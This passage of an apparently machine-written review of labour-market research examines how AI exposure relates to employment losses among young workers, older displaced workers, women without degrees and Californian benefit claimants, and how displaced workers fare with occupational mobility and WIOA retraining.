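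The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the census data show young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. The decline is therefore well supported in white-collar industries, but its size across the economy is unclear.

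From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, so the data don't show mass job loss. According to ADP's Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, the slowdown continued in July, when employment was 0.1 percent higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent higher in the least exposed.

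### Older workers who lose their jobs

Among people who have lost a job, older workers are doing worse. The investment bank Goldman Sachs used a government survey of displaced workers to study more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. People displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to look 'long-lasting'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The delay in getting back to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and about three weeks for those under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

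Goldman also found that people displaced from exposed jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. But the survey recorded whether people were working in January 2026, when few of those who had lost jobs during 2025 had been out of work for a full year.

The age gap also appears among displaced workers in general. Of all workers who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. If Goldman compared its older group with displaced workers of every age, part of the five weeks would reflect the trouble older people have after any layoff.

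The payroll study and Goldman's analysis count different things, so they can appear to disagree about which age group AI hurts. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, of whom ten leave each year, and normally hires ten graduates to replace them. After adopting AI, it hires only four. Employment falls to 94 without any dismissals, and the payroll data show six fewer young workers. Goldman's data leave out the six graduates who weren't hired, because they had no job to lose.

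If the insurer also dismisses a 58-year-old handler, the employment total for her age group barely changes, so the payroll data still show steady employment among older workers. But if she searches for work for eight months, all eight months count in Goldman's average. The two problems may also share a cause, since an industry that has stopped hiring beginners probably has few openings for her too.

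Goldman's analysis of data going back to 1979 suggests that losing a job to technology can do lasting damage. People who lost jobs this way had slower earnings growth afterwards than other displaced workers, and they were persistently more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, the earnings losses of younger, college-educated and urban workers were about half those of the others. It is too early to know whether people displaced from AI-exposed jobs will fare the same way.

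### Women without a college degree

In AI-exposed occupations, women's employment has grown more slowly than men's. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. The table gives the difference in employment growth linked to a one-point higher exposure score, as reported in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026).

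| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5, so one point is more than a quarter of the scale and is not the same as a one-percentage-point rise in the share of tasks AI can do. The figures compare different occupations and do not show what happens when one occupation's exposure rises.

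The percentages compound with each point on the scale. In Pew's estimates, men's employment fell by 4.9 percent in occupations scoring 0 and rose by 17.8 percent in those scoring 3.5. The ratio is 1.178 / 0.951, or 1.24, matching 6.3 percent growth per point compounded over 3.5 points. If the same rule applies to women with no more than a high-school education, their employment growth would be about 18 percent lower in an occupation two points higher on the scale (0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82).

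Women as a whole did not lose jobs in exposed occupations. Their estimated employment change ranged from −0.1 percent at the bottom of the scale to +0.5 percent at the top. The losses were among women without degrees, who often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Men without degrees work mostly in jobs with little exposure, such as truck driving and construction, so their gain of 8.8 percent per point applies to the fairly small number in exposed jobs.

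The overall figure for women is slightly positive even though the figures for two of the three education groups are negative. This is probably because more women now have degrees, and graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. If a secretary who never went to college retires and a female graduate replaces her, the job still exists but counts as a loss for women with less education. Some of the 9.5 percent could therefore reflect better-educated women taking over the same jobs.

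Pew's results fit the prediction that women in clerical work would be exposed to AI, but they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the pandemic or older office software. Although Pew left out the data for 2020 to 2022, any job that disappeared in those years and never came back still counts as a loss between the two periods. Secretarial work had also been shrinking for decades before language models appeared.

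The payroll data partly support a gender gap after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women worked in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. They attribute the steeper fall to the number of young women in the highly exposed occupations that are declining.

### Layoffs in California, and the evidence on race

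Unemployment claims measure layoffs more directly. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched claims up to May 2026 with the AI exposure of each person's previous occupation. They found no statewide rise in claims from exposed jobs that they could link to AI, although highly exposed occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–19 to 30.3 percent in 2023–25.

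Claims rose among graduates, although the statewide total does not show it. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees who had worked in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed jobs also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring at the time, which probably explains much of the 2023 peak but is a weaker explanation for the 2026 level.

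To check their method, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from these firms jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of those laid off filed within ten weeks. The method can therefore detect large AI layoffs. It misses people who find work quickly, the self-employed, and young people who have not worked long enough to qualify, which may be why claims show no particular rise among the young.

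These claims are also the most direct 2026 evidence on race. In the technical appendix, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues report that claims from highly exposed jobs moved roughly together for most racial and ethnic groups. The exception was Asian workers, whose claims rose by more than 25 percent between November 2022 and July 2023 and stayed high through May 2026.

The rise in claims from Asian workers fits what exposure scores predicted. An earlier Pew study had listed Asian Americans, women and college graduates among the most exposed groups, according to Scripps News' *New study shows who is more at risk for AI job displacement*. But the rise was smaller when Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues measured exposure by actual use of Claude, and claims from Asian workers in jobs with little exposure also rose somewhat. The researchers also didn't divide claims by the number of workers, so claims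 could have risen because more Asian people took exposed jobs, even if each worker's risk stayed the same.

One state's benefit claims are not enough to tell whether AI has hurt Black, Hispanic, Asian or White workers differently across the country. The claims also don't show when employers stop hiring a group, which is how most of the damage to young workers has happened. The payroll study could in principle fill this gap, but it reports differences by gender and region, not race. McKinsey forecast in November 2026 that Black and Latino workers are more likely to need a new occupation, but these figures can't confirm or refute that because it concerns the years ahead.

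### What was already happening before ChatGPT

Employers gave AI as the reason for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of the total. But a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, so researchers have looked at when jobs exposed to AI began to worsen. If language models were the cause, that should have happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

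*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, January 2026, revised October) uses unemployment records from 2015 to 2025 to estimate the risk that someone in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits. That risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, but the advantage began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had disappeared in some later quarters. After the release, the risk in exposed jobs levelled off.

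Interest rates fit this timing better. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and the gap between exposed and other occupations narrowed as rates rose. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

Benefit records largely miss new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's release. This finding challenges the payroll study more strongly because it concerns the same kind of worker. But the job histories end in December 2024, so they cannot explain why young workers in exposed jobs fell further behind in 2025 and 2026.

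In their August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the decline began before ChatGPT. They find that during the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 took young people's relative employment in the most exposed jobs well below its 2018–19 level.

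They also argue that interest rates cannot account for the later fall, because it continued after rates had peaked. When they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the most exposed fifth's shortfall relative to the least exposed fifth stayed at 18 percentage points. But this adjustment is limited because it measures sensitivity using rate changes before 2020. That measure mostly reflects industries that make or build things and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

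Education is a harder problem for the payroll study. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall to 9 points, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. The data do not show why the shortfall shrinks. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs in general. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

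The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Frank and colleagues mainly measure unemployment among people who have already worked, and the payroll study also finds no rise in departures from exposed jobs. Some of the weakness in these occupations clearly began before AI could have caused it. The further decline in hiring of young people since then needs another explanation. AI is plausibly part of that explanation, especially because the decline is steepest where people use AI to do whole tasks.

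### Which predictions fit so far

The language-model scores have identified the occupations where young people's employment is weakening better than the routine measures have. Both would flag much of customer service, but only the language-model scores would flag software development, which the taxonomy classifies as nonroutine analytical work. This comparison relies on example occupations because none of these studies grouped jobs by how routine they are.

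Neither measure predicted that the youngest workers would be hurt first. The Pew Research Center found that in 2022, 37 percent of workers aged 16 to 24 were in the jobs least exposed to AI and 12 percent were in the most exposed. Both measures give everyone in an occupation the same score, so neither could show that employers would stop hiring beginners and keep experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the age pattern might be explained by whether an occupation depends on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, or tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. This division splits the nonroutine category, with analysing data counted as codified and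 coaching others as tacit. The evidence on codified knowledge is weak, because its link to slower employment growth for young people is no longer statistically clear after adjusting for education.

The data only partly support the prediction that older women in clerical work would suffer. Women without degrees lost ground in exposed jobs, but Pew's published comparison doesn't separate women by age. In the payroll data, workers over 50 in the most exposed occupations did about as well as those in the least exposed. So far, these figures don't fit Cole and colleagues' suggestion that routine work makes older people more likely to lose their jobs, although older people who do lose exposed jobs have a harder time afterwards.

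White and Asian professionals are highly exposed to AI, as predicted, but experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs. The main sign of harm to this group is an increase in benefit claims among graduates and Asian workers in California.

These studies don't test the prediction that robots would threaten Black and Hispanic men in manual jobs, because they all measure exposure to language models. Pew found that men's employment fell by about 5 percent in occupations with no AI exposure, but it did not examine whether robots were the cause or which groups of men were affected.

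## What lets a displaced worker move to a new occupation, and does the taxonomy measure it?

Displaced workers can change occupation most easily if the new work resembles the old, nearby employers are hiring for it, and the workers can afford to search or train. The taxonomy helps with only the first, because its five task scores can show which jobs are alike but don't cover a worker's savings, location, licences or age.

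AI exposure describes the job a displaced worker has left. The worker's prospects also depend on what the next job requires, how many openings there are and whether AI can do its tasks too.

### How far apart two jobs are

Economists use task distance to measure how much the work in two occupations differs. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, calculated it from surveys that asked German employees which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, selling or teaching. Each occupation becomes a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who do each task. They compared the lists using cosine similarity:

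Similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Distance = 1 − similarity

Here a and b are the two occupations' scores on the same task, and Σ is the sum over all tasks. The distance is 0 if two jobs combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

The same calculation works with the taxonomy's five scores. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Occupation (invented scores) | Nonroutine analytical | Nonroutine interpersonal | Routine cognitive | Routine manual | Nonroutine physical |
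|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical secretary | 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck driver | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

For customer service representatives and medical secretaries, the products of the scores add up to 16 + 30 + 72 + 4 + 2 = 124. The square roots in the formula are 11 and 11.4, so the similarity is 124 / (11 × 11.4), or 0.99, and the distance is 0.01. For customer service representatives and truck drivers, the products add up to 73, the similarity is 0.56 and the distance is 0.44. On tasks alone, medical secretary is a better move for a customer service representative than truck driver.

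In Gathmann and Schönberg's model, people who change occupation keep more of what they learned on the job if the new occupation is similar to the old one. Their data on the careers of more than 100,000 German workers fit this. People moved to similar occupations much more often than if they had chosen at random among the available jobs. Pay in the old job also predicted pay in the new one better when the two were similar.

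A displaced worker's estimated wage loss depends heavily on how similar the new occupation is to the old one. Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that a university graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation loses about 12 percent of his wage if he moves to a similar occupation (the 10th percentile of distance for actual moves) and about 30 percent if he moves to a distant one (the 90th percentile). They calculated these losses from estimated returns to experience, not by comparing two groups of displaced workers, and their data cover only West German men who started work in 1975 or later. They also found that people who went through unemployment made longer moves than those who went straight from one job to another, so displaced workers may be especially likely to lose the value of their experience.

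### What task distance leaves out

Five scores may be enough to show the broad pattern, since Gathmann and Schönberg got similar results when they combined their 19 tasks into three groups. But broad scores are less useful for advising one person. A medical secretary needs to know medical terms and how to bill insurers, and the five scores measure neither. Scotese's finer measures showed that a few broad categories can also hide many of the moves people make.

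Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of tasks, not how much skill they take. A job with half the customer service representative's score on every task would be at a distance of zero from that job. The distance is also the same in both directions, although moving one way is often harder than moving the other. A nurse could become a medical assistant fairly quickly, but a medical assistant needs a nursing qualification and a licence to become a nurse. Truck drivers also need a commercial licence, which the task scores don't record.

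People do not always move into well-paid work, even when it suits their education. Among the college graduates Scotese followed, moves into technology and information tasks brought some of the largest and most lasting pay gains, but relatively few people made them. She suggests that these workers had already made important decisions about their education before demand for such tasks grew.

### When the nearest job is exposed too

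Task distance also doesn't show whether the new job is any safer from automation. Medical secretaries have an exposure score of 62 percent in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), which uses Eloundou and colleagues' language-model measure. That is above the 46 percent cutoff for the most exposed quarter of workers, so the customer service representative's easiest move, to medical secretary, is into another highly exposed job. This problem is likely to be common, because AI that can do a task in one occupation can usually do it in similar ones. Truck driving is much less exposed to language models, but it is among the occupations most exposed to robotics.

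Song, Brand and colleagues, in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, examined where Americans in highly exposed occupations went when they changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. They used government projections to sort occupations into growing, stable and declining. Of the people who left a declining occupation, 38 percent went to another declining one. Only 30 percent of such moves led to an occupation with median pay at least 5 percent higher, compared with 43 percent of moves from declining to growing occupations. (These two figures are estimates for White workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school education.)

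Song and colleagues' best-known figure is that the odds of moving from a declining occupation to another declining one were 5.2 times the odds of moving to a growing one, after adjusting for the number of jobs in each occupation. Without that adjustment, about 38 percent of people who left declining occupations went to another declining one, and about 28 percent went to a growing one. Among people who left stable occupations, 29 percent went to growing ones and 23 percent to declining ones. The "trap" is therefore mostly that people from declining occupations end up in other declining occupations instead of stable ones. The figures include people who changed jobs by choice, and most of the period was before ChatGPT.

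AI could also block the usual routes to better jobs. In the Brookings Institution report *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) studied "Gateway" occupations, which have historically helped people without four-year degrees build skills and move into higher-paid work. Nearly 11 million people without four-year degrees hold Gateway jobs that are highly exposed to AI, and almost half of the pathways from Gateway jobs to higher-paid ones are highly exposed. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck pointed out that AI can disrupt these pathways without displacing anyone. If a firm stops hiring receptionists, for example, nobody can start there as a receptionist and work up to office manager.

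### Whether losing a routine job costs more

People who lose routine jobs tend to have a harder time recovering. Blien, Dauth and Roth (2019), in *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied 312,634 German workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2010. They measured how routine an occupation was by the share of its workers who said their employer almost always prescribed their work in minute detail and the same steps almost always repeated. The question about prescribed work is closer to the economists' definition of routine than the usual O*NET items.

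In the first full quarter after a layoff, average earnings were 29 percent lower than before. Workers whose occupation was five percentage points (one standard deviation) more routine than a similar occupation lost about another 3 percent of their former earnings. Over six years, this extra loss came to about €4,600, or roughly 2 percent of what they would have earned at their old pay. The layoff itself therefore reduced earnings much more than this difference in routine work did.

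Almost 90 percent of the extra loss in the first quarter came from time out of work. Later, lower pay accounted for about a third of the extra loss. Workers from more routine jobs were less likely to return to a similar occupation. They tended to enter new occupations near the bottom of the pay range and were less likely to find work in another county.

The penalty was clearest for people with vocational training, and there was no sign of it among university graduates. It was smaller within each education group than for all workers together, so part of the €4,600 arises because people in routine jobs tend to have less education. Blien and colleagues found little difference by age, but they left out people over about 50, for whom losing a job may be hardest. *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (Yakymovych, 2022) concluded that in Sweden, too, the effects on the most exposed workers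 can be severe and hard to relieve.

How fast an occupation's requirements change may matter more than how routine it is. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) estimates that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States. The paper measures technological change by the growth in employers' demand for computer and software skills in online job ads between 2007 and 2017. Displaced workers who lacked the new skills moved to occupations where they could still use their old ones, but for lower pay.

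New skill requirements could easily force someone out of a nonroutine occupation. A marketing manager's work doesn't follow written rules, but a manager who never learned data software may have to leave the field if most vacancies now require experience with it. The old job's low routine score wouldn't reflect that risk. Learning the software might be a better use of retraining for this manager than preparing for a different occupation.

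### Savings, location and age

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure more of what affects a displaced worker's prospects. Their index of adaptive capacity has four equally weighted components and covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the American workforce. The table shows how strongly each component is correlated with AI exposure.

| Component | How Manning and Aguirre measure it | Correlation with exposure |
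|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth in the occupation, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts | 0.59 |
| Location | Number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | 0.43 |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | 0.23 |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the index | 0.15 |

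Manning and Aguirre combine the components by converting each to standard deviations from the average, reversing the sign for age and taking the mean. They then rank occupations in percentiles, weighted by employment.

The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50, so people in exposed jobs tend to be better placed to cope with losing them. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity, and 4.5 million are in between.

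Marketing managers and medical secretaries have almost the same exposure, at 60 and 62 percent, but marketing managers are at the 100th percentile for adaptive capacity and medical secretaries are at the 23rd. A measure of exposure alone would miss this difference. About five million of the 6.1 million are office clerks, general secretaries or medical secretaries. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women.

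The total of 6.1 million depends on the cut-off. Almost a million people work as receptionists, an occupation at the 30th percentile, just above the bottom quarter. Moving the cut-off from the 25th to the 30th percentile would add about 1.3 million people, for a total of 7.4 million.

The correlations in the table also show that exposed workers look adaptable mainly because they have more savings and work in places with more jobs. Transferable skills, the only component that task scores could measure, have a much weaker link to exposure. Manning and Aguirre left routine task intensity out of the main index, and versions that included measures of routine work gave broadly similar results.

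Their measure of transferable skills uses cosine similarity too, but with O*NET's detailed ratings of skills and work activities instead of five task scores:

Transferability = Σ(jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / Σ(jobs × (1 + growth))

Each term covers one possible destination occupation, "jobs" is the number of people who work in it now, and "growth" is its projected growth over ten years. An occupation that the government expects to shrink by 20 percent therefore still counts at 80 percent of its current size. The formula leaves out whether AI could do the destination's tasks, so medical secretary counts as a good option for a customer service representative. This omission probably makes clerical workers' skills look more useful for finding safe work than they are.

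High adaptive capacity also doesn't mean a worker can retrain. A 62-year-old with large savings, for example, might cope well with losing a job by retiring. Savings let people search for longer and with less hardship, but the studies Manning and Aguirre review find little evidence that this leads to better pay. The evidence that transferable skills help people recover is more direct. One study they cite found that earnings losses after displacement were 1 to 4 percent smaller when skills were 10 percentage points more transferable.

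### Objections to the index

Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, commented on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025). His main objection is that exposure does not necessarily reduce demand for an occupation, especially if AI takes over only a few of its tasks. Manning and Aguirre agree that neither exposure nor their index predicts who will lose a job.

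His second objection is that people can lose their jobs even when demand for their occupation grows. He cites a paper he co-wrote, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), which followed American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. Technologies that increased demand for an occupation raised the earnings of people entering it but modestly reduced the earnings of those already there. The losses were greatest for older workers and for those who earned more than their colleagues, perhaps because the skills behind their higher pay had become less useful.

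A score that gives everyone in an occupation the same value can hide differences between workers. If AI increases demand for accountants who can supervise software, the occupation may look safe while experienced accountants lose their jobs to younger ones. The highest-paid accountants might also have the most savings, so they could look adaptable even though they have the most pay to lose.

Papanikolaou also questions Manning and Aguirre's decision to leave housing wealth out of the index, since a home is many families' main form of saving. They exclude it because people cannot spend it quickly and owning a home can make it harder to move. He would prefer to weight the components by how much each one helps people after job loss. Manning and Aguirre say they chose equal weights for simplicity and that some components may matter more than others. Their main pattern holds when the index is built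 in other ways, but the ranking of individual occupations is less certain. For some occupations, the savings figure may come from as few as 15 survey respondents.

An occupation's average can also differ greatly from an individual worker's situation. The index ranks computer network architects near the top and gives all of them the same score. Manning and colleagues give the example of two workers in that occupation. One is 30, has worked in several industries and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent an entire career at one small company in a smaller market.

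Most of the evidence behind the index comes from layoffs that affected one employer or area while similar jobs elsewhere remained available. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' own characteristics. A customer service representative who has savings, lives in a large city and is well suited to work as a medical secretary could still find that clinics have stopped hiring medical secretaries.

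## What happened to workers from exposed jobs who used federal job training?

People from AI-exposed jobs who took federally funded training later earned more than similar people who only got help looking for work. The training may have caused only part of that difference, because randomised trials of American job training have found much smaller gains. Most people who use the federal system get no training, and on average their next job is about as routine as their last.

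### What WIOA pays for

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 funds most federal help for jobseekers. It replaced the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (Barnow and Smith, 2015). Local job centres offer job matching and career advice, but people who want a course, such as a nursing degree or a class in data analysis, have to go through a caseworker. WIOA's Adult programme gives priority to people on low incomes or public benefits, and its Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have been laid off or given notice.

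In 2022 WIOA served nearly 300,000 adults, 212,000 dislocated workers and 37,000 young people, according to figures that Senator Bernie Sanders gave the Senate HELP Committee. Another 2.3 million people used its employment services. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report that about 200,000 people a year get training vouchers, at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 per person. They can choose from more than 75,000 courses but have no comparable figures on how well each one works. Congress was moving to renew WIOA in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's workforce law is stuck in 2014* (2026).

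### One score for pay and routine work

Jacobs and Canedy studied about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA between 2017 and 2023. They compared people's average earnings in the three quarters before they joined with their earnings in the four quarters afterwards. They also gave each person's old and new occupations Acemoglu and Autor's scores for routine cognitive and routine manual work. They then combined the changes into a "Retrainability Index":

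Index = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

W is the change in earnings, C the change in routine cognitive work and M the change in routine manual work, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone whose pay and tasks stay the same scores 0. Jacobs and Canedy count any score above 0 as a positive outcome. This is a low standard, since a cashier who returns to the same job with a small raise meets it.

The index subtracts C and M, so a positive value for either means a move to more routine work and lowers the index. Jacobs and Canedy's guide to their results tables mistakenly describes positive values of C and M as improvement. For people who received training, W averaged 0.17, C 0.02 and M 0.06. Subtracting the routine changes gives 0.085 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.065, which matches the reported average of 0.06 after rounding. Adding them would give 0.105. Trainees therefore moved, on average, into slightly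 more routine work, mostly manual, although Jacobs and Canedy describe the shift as a modest improvement.

The researchers chose routine scores to measure the automation that workers faced before 2023, when AI had barely begun to affect employment. They acknowledge that someone who moves to less routine work could become more exposed to AI, as a packer who became a paralegal would.

### Who came out ahead

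Only about 5 percent of participants received training. Among people with enough data, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. For the middle half of participants, the routine cognitive score changed by less than a hundredth of the scale.

Among those who trained, customer service was the most common previous occupation, at 4.2 percent, followed by cashier. After training, 16.1 percent drove heavy trucks, by far the largest group, and another 10 percent were registered or practical nurses. Workers moving into trucking probably explain much of the rise in routine manual work.

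The table gives the share of each group with a positive outcome and the group's average change in earnings, W.

| Group | Positive outcome | Average W |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–19 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Aged 20–24 | 65% | 0.13 |
| Aged 40–44 | 56% | 0.09 |
| Aged 55–59 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 | 47% | 0.04 |
| Men | 58% | 0.11 |
| Women | 58% | 0.10 |
| Black | 62% | 0.11 |
| White | 56% | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 56% | 0.11 |
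| Asian | 55% | 0.08 |
| Adult programme | 66% | 0.20 |
| Dislocated Worker programme | 49% | 0.06 |

The decline with age comes from earnings. The averages for C and M are between 0.01 and 0.02 at every age in the table, so older participants did no worse than younger ones at moving away from routine work, though both groups hardly moved.

Some of the young people's success only reflects the start of their working lives. The records show total earnings per quarter, not hourly pay, so a teenager who worked a few shifts a week and then went full-time counts as a success even at the same hourly wage. The average W is also a poor guide to the typical participant. In one sample, the average is 0.11 but the median is only 0.02, because a cluster of people scored near 0.8. A score that high means that earnings multiplied many times over. These people probably had almost no recorded earnings before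 they joined, though Jacobs and Canedy suggest that they moved into much better-paid occupations.

The 49 percent for the Dislocated Worker programme is the most relevant figure in the table for judging who can recover from losing a job. Its participants had usually held steady jobs, so they had more pay to regain. The index measures change, so it favours people who start from a lower position. People on low incomes scored 63 percent, compared with 56 percent for others, and people who had not finished high school scored 60 percent, compared with 49 percent for those with advanced degrees.

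It also leaves out anyone with no earnings after the programme, which removes many of the worst outcomes. Jacobs and Canedy point out that the true decline with age may therefore be steeper.

### Why the old job hides age and race

Jacobs and Canedy also built a model to predict who would have a positive outcome. It consists of decision trees, which repeatedly split people into groups using whichever characteristic best separates successes from failures. The model was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for guessing "success" for everyone.

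The person's previous occupation was the most useful predictor, followed by their previous industry and the local board that ran the programme. On a common measure of how much each characteristic shifts the predictions, occupation scored 0.72, age 0.06, and race and sex 0.01 each. Age still matters despite its low score. The table shows a gap of 28 points between teenagers and people in their early sixties.

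Older participants can succeed less often than younger ones even if adding age to a model that already includes former job doesn't improve its predictions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 percent of former cashiers succeed and 40 percent of former claims managers do, whatever their age. Of 100 young participants, 90 were cashiers and 10 were claims managers, so 63 + 4 = 67 succeed. Of 100 older participants, 10 were cashiers and 90 were claims managers, so 7 + 36 = 43 succeed. The older group's success rate is 24 points lower entirely because more of its members were claims managers.

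The same applies to race if Black and White workers hold different jobs or live in different places. When Jacobs and Canedy removed the information about place and programme from the model, the score for race rose from 0.01 to 0.04. They warn that the low scores do not mean the labour market treats everyone equally.

The strength of occupation as a predictor doesn't show that its task scores are useful, because a job title also reflects pay, schooling and how many employers are hiring. How routine the old job was explains only 5 or 6 percent of the variation in the index. Even that small link is partly automatic, because someone from a very routine job has more room to move to a less routine one.

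### Trainees and similar jobseekers

Comparing people's earnings before and after a programme cannot show what they would have earned without it. To estimate this, Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both people in a pair had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations for AI exposure, using the 2018 score. Among people who met these conditions, the researchers chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, income status, location and several other characteristics.

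In the August 2025 version of the study, which covers 2012 to 2023, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the similar workers they were matched with, a gain of roughly 14 percent. All amounts from the August version are in 2010 prices. The gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs. More trainees came from the most exposed fifth of occupations than from any other fifth.

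Trainees aiming for a highly exposed occupation gained less, about $1,039 a quarter. Hyman and colleagues call this a 29 percent penalty compared with exposed workers who pursued more general training. But the 29 percent is measured against $1,470, the average gain for all trainees from exposed jobs, including those aiming for another exposed job. It therefore does not cleanly compare people who chose highly exposed work with people who avoided it.

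In the revised version, which adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues now report that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 from 2022 to 2024. Workers from less exposed jobs had large gains throughout, whereas the August version had attributed both groups' gains largely to the most recent years. The 29 percent penalty no longer appears in the abstract.

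Hyman and colleagues have also changed their explanation. In August, they emphasised the tight labour market, in which employers short of staff were more willing to hire someone with a new certificate. They now attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills that complement AI. Both explanations could be right, since a haulage firm that can't find drivers is more likely to hire a former call-centre worker. But if the gains depended on a shortage of workers, they would be smaller in a future where AI displaces many people at once and more people need retraining. The evidence on this is unsettled, because an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, which Hyman and colleagues cite, suggested that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

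Jacobs and Canedy's results seem to move the other way. Their share of positive outcomes peaked at 65 percent for the 2020 programme year and dropped to 48 percent for 2023. Both trends can be true because Hyman and colleagues measure how a trainee's earnings changed relative to her match's. A gain of $2,900 could mean that the trainee's earnings rose by $2,900 while her match's did not change, or that hers rose by $400 while her match's fell by $2,500. High inflation in those years would have pulled down real earnings for both.

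### One move under both indexes

Suppose a customer service representative trains as a truck driver and her earnings rise from $7,000 to $10,000 a quarter. Only one of the two studies' indexes would count this move as a success.

The invented task scores used earlier to compare these two jobs can also illustrate Jacobs and Canedy's index. Customer service scored 8 out of 10 for routine cognitive work and 2 for routine manual work, and truck driving scored 4 and 6. Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 gives C = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and M = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

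Jacobs and Canedy convert earnings with the inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹, which behaves like a logarithm but can also handle zero. They then divide the change by the range in the data. If earnings in the data ran from nothing to $40,000 a quarter, the result would be:

W = (sinh⁻¹(10,000) − sinh⁻¹(7,000)) / sinh⁻¹(40,000) = (9.90 − 9.55) / 11.29 = 0.03

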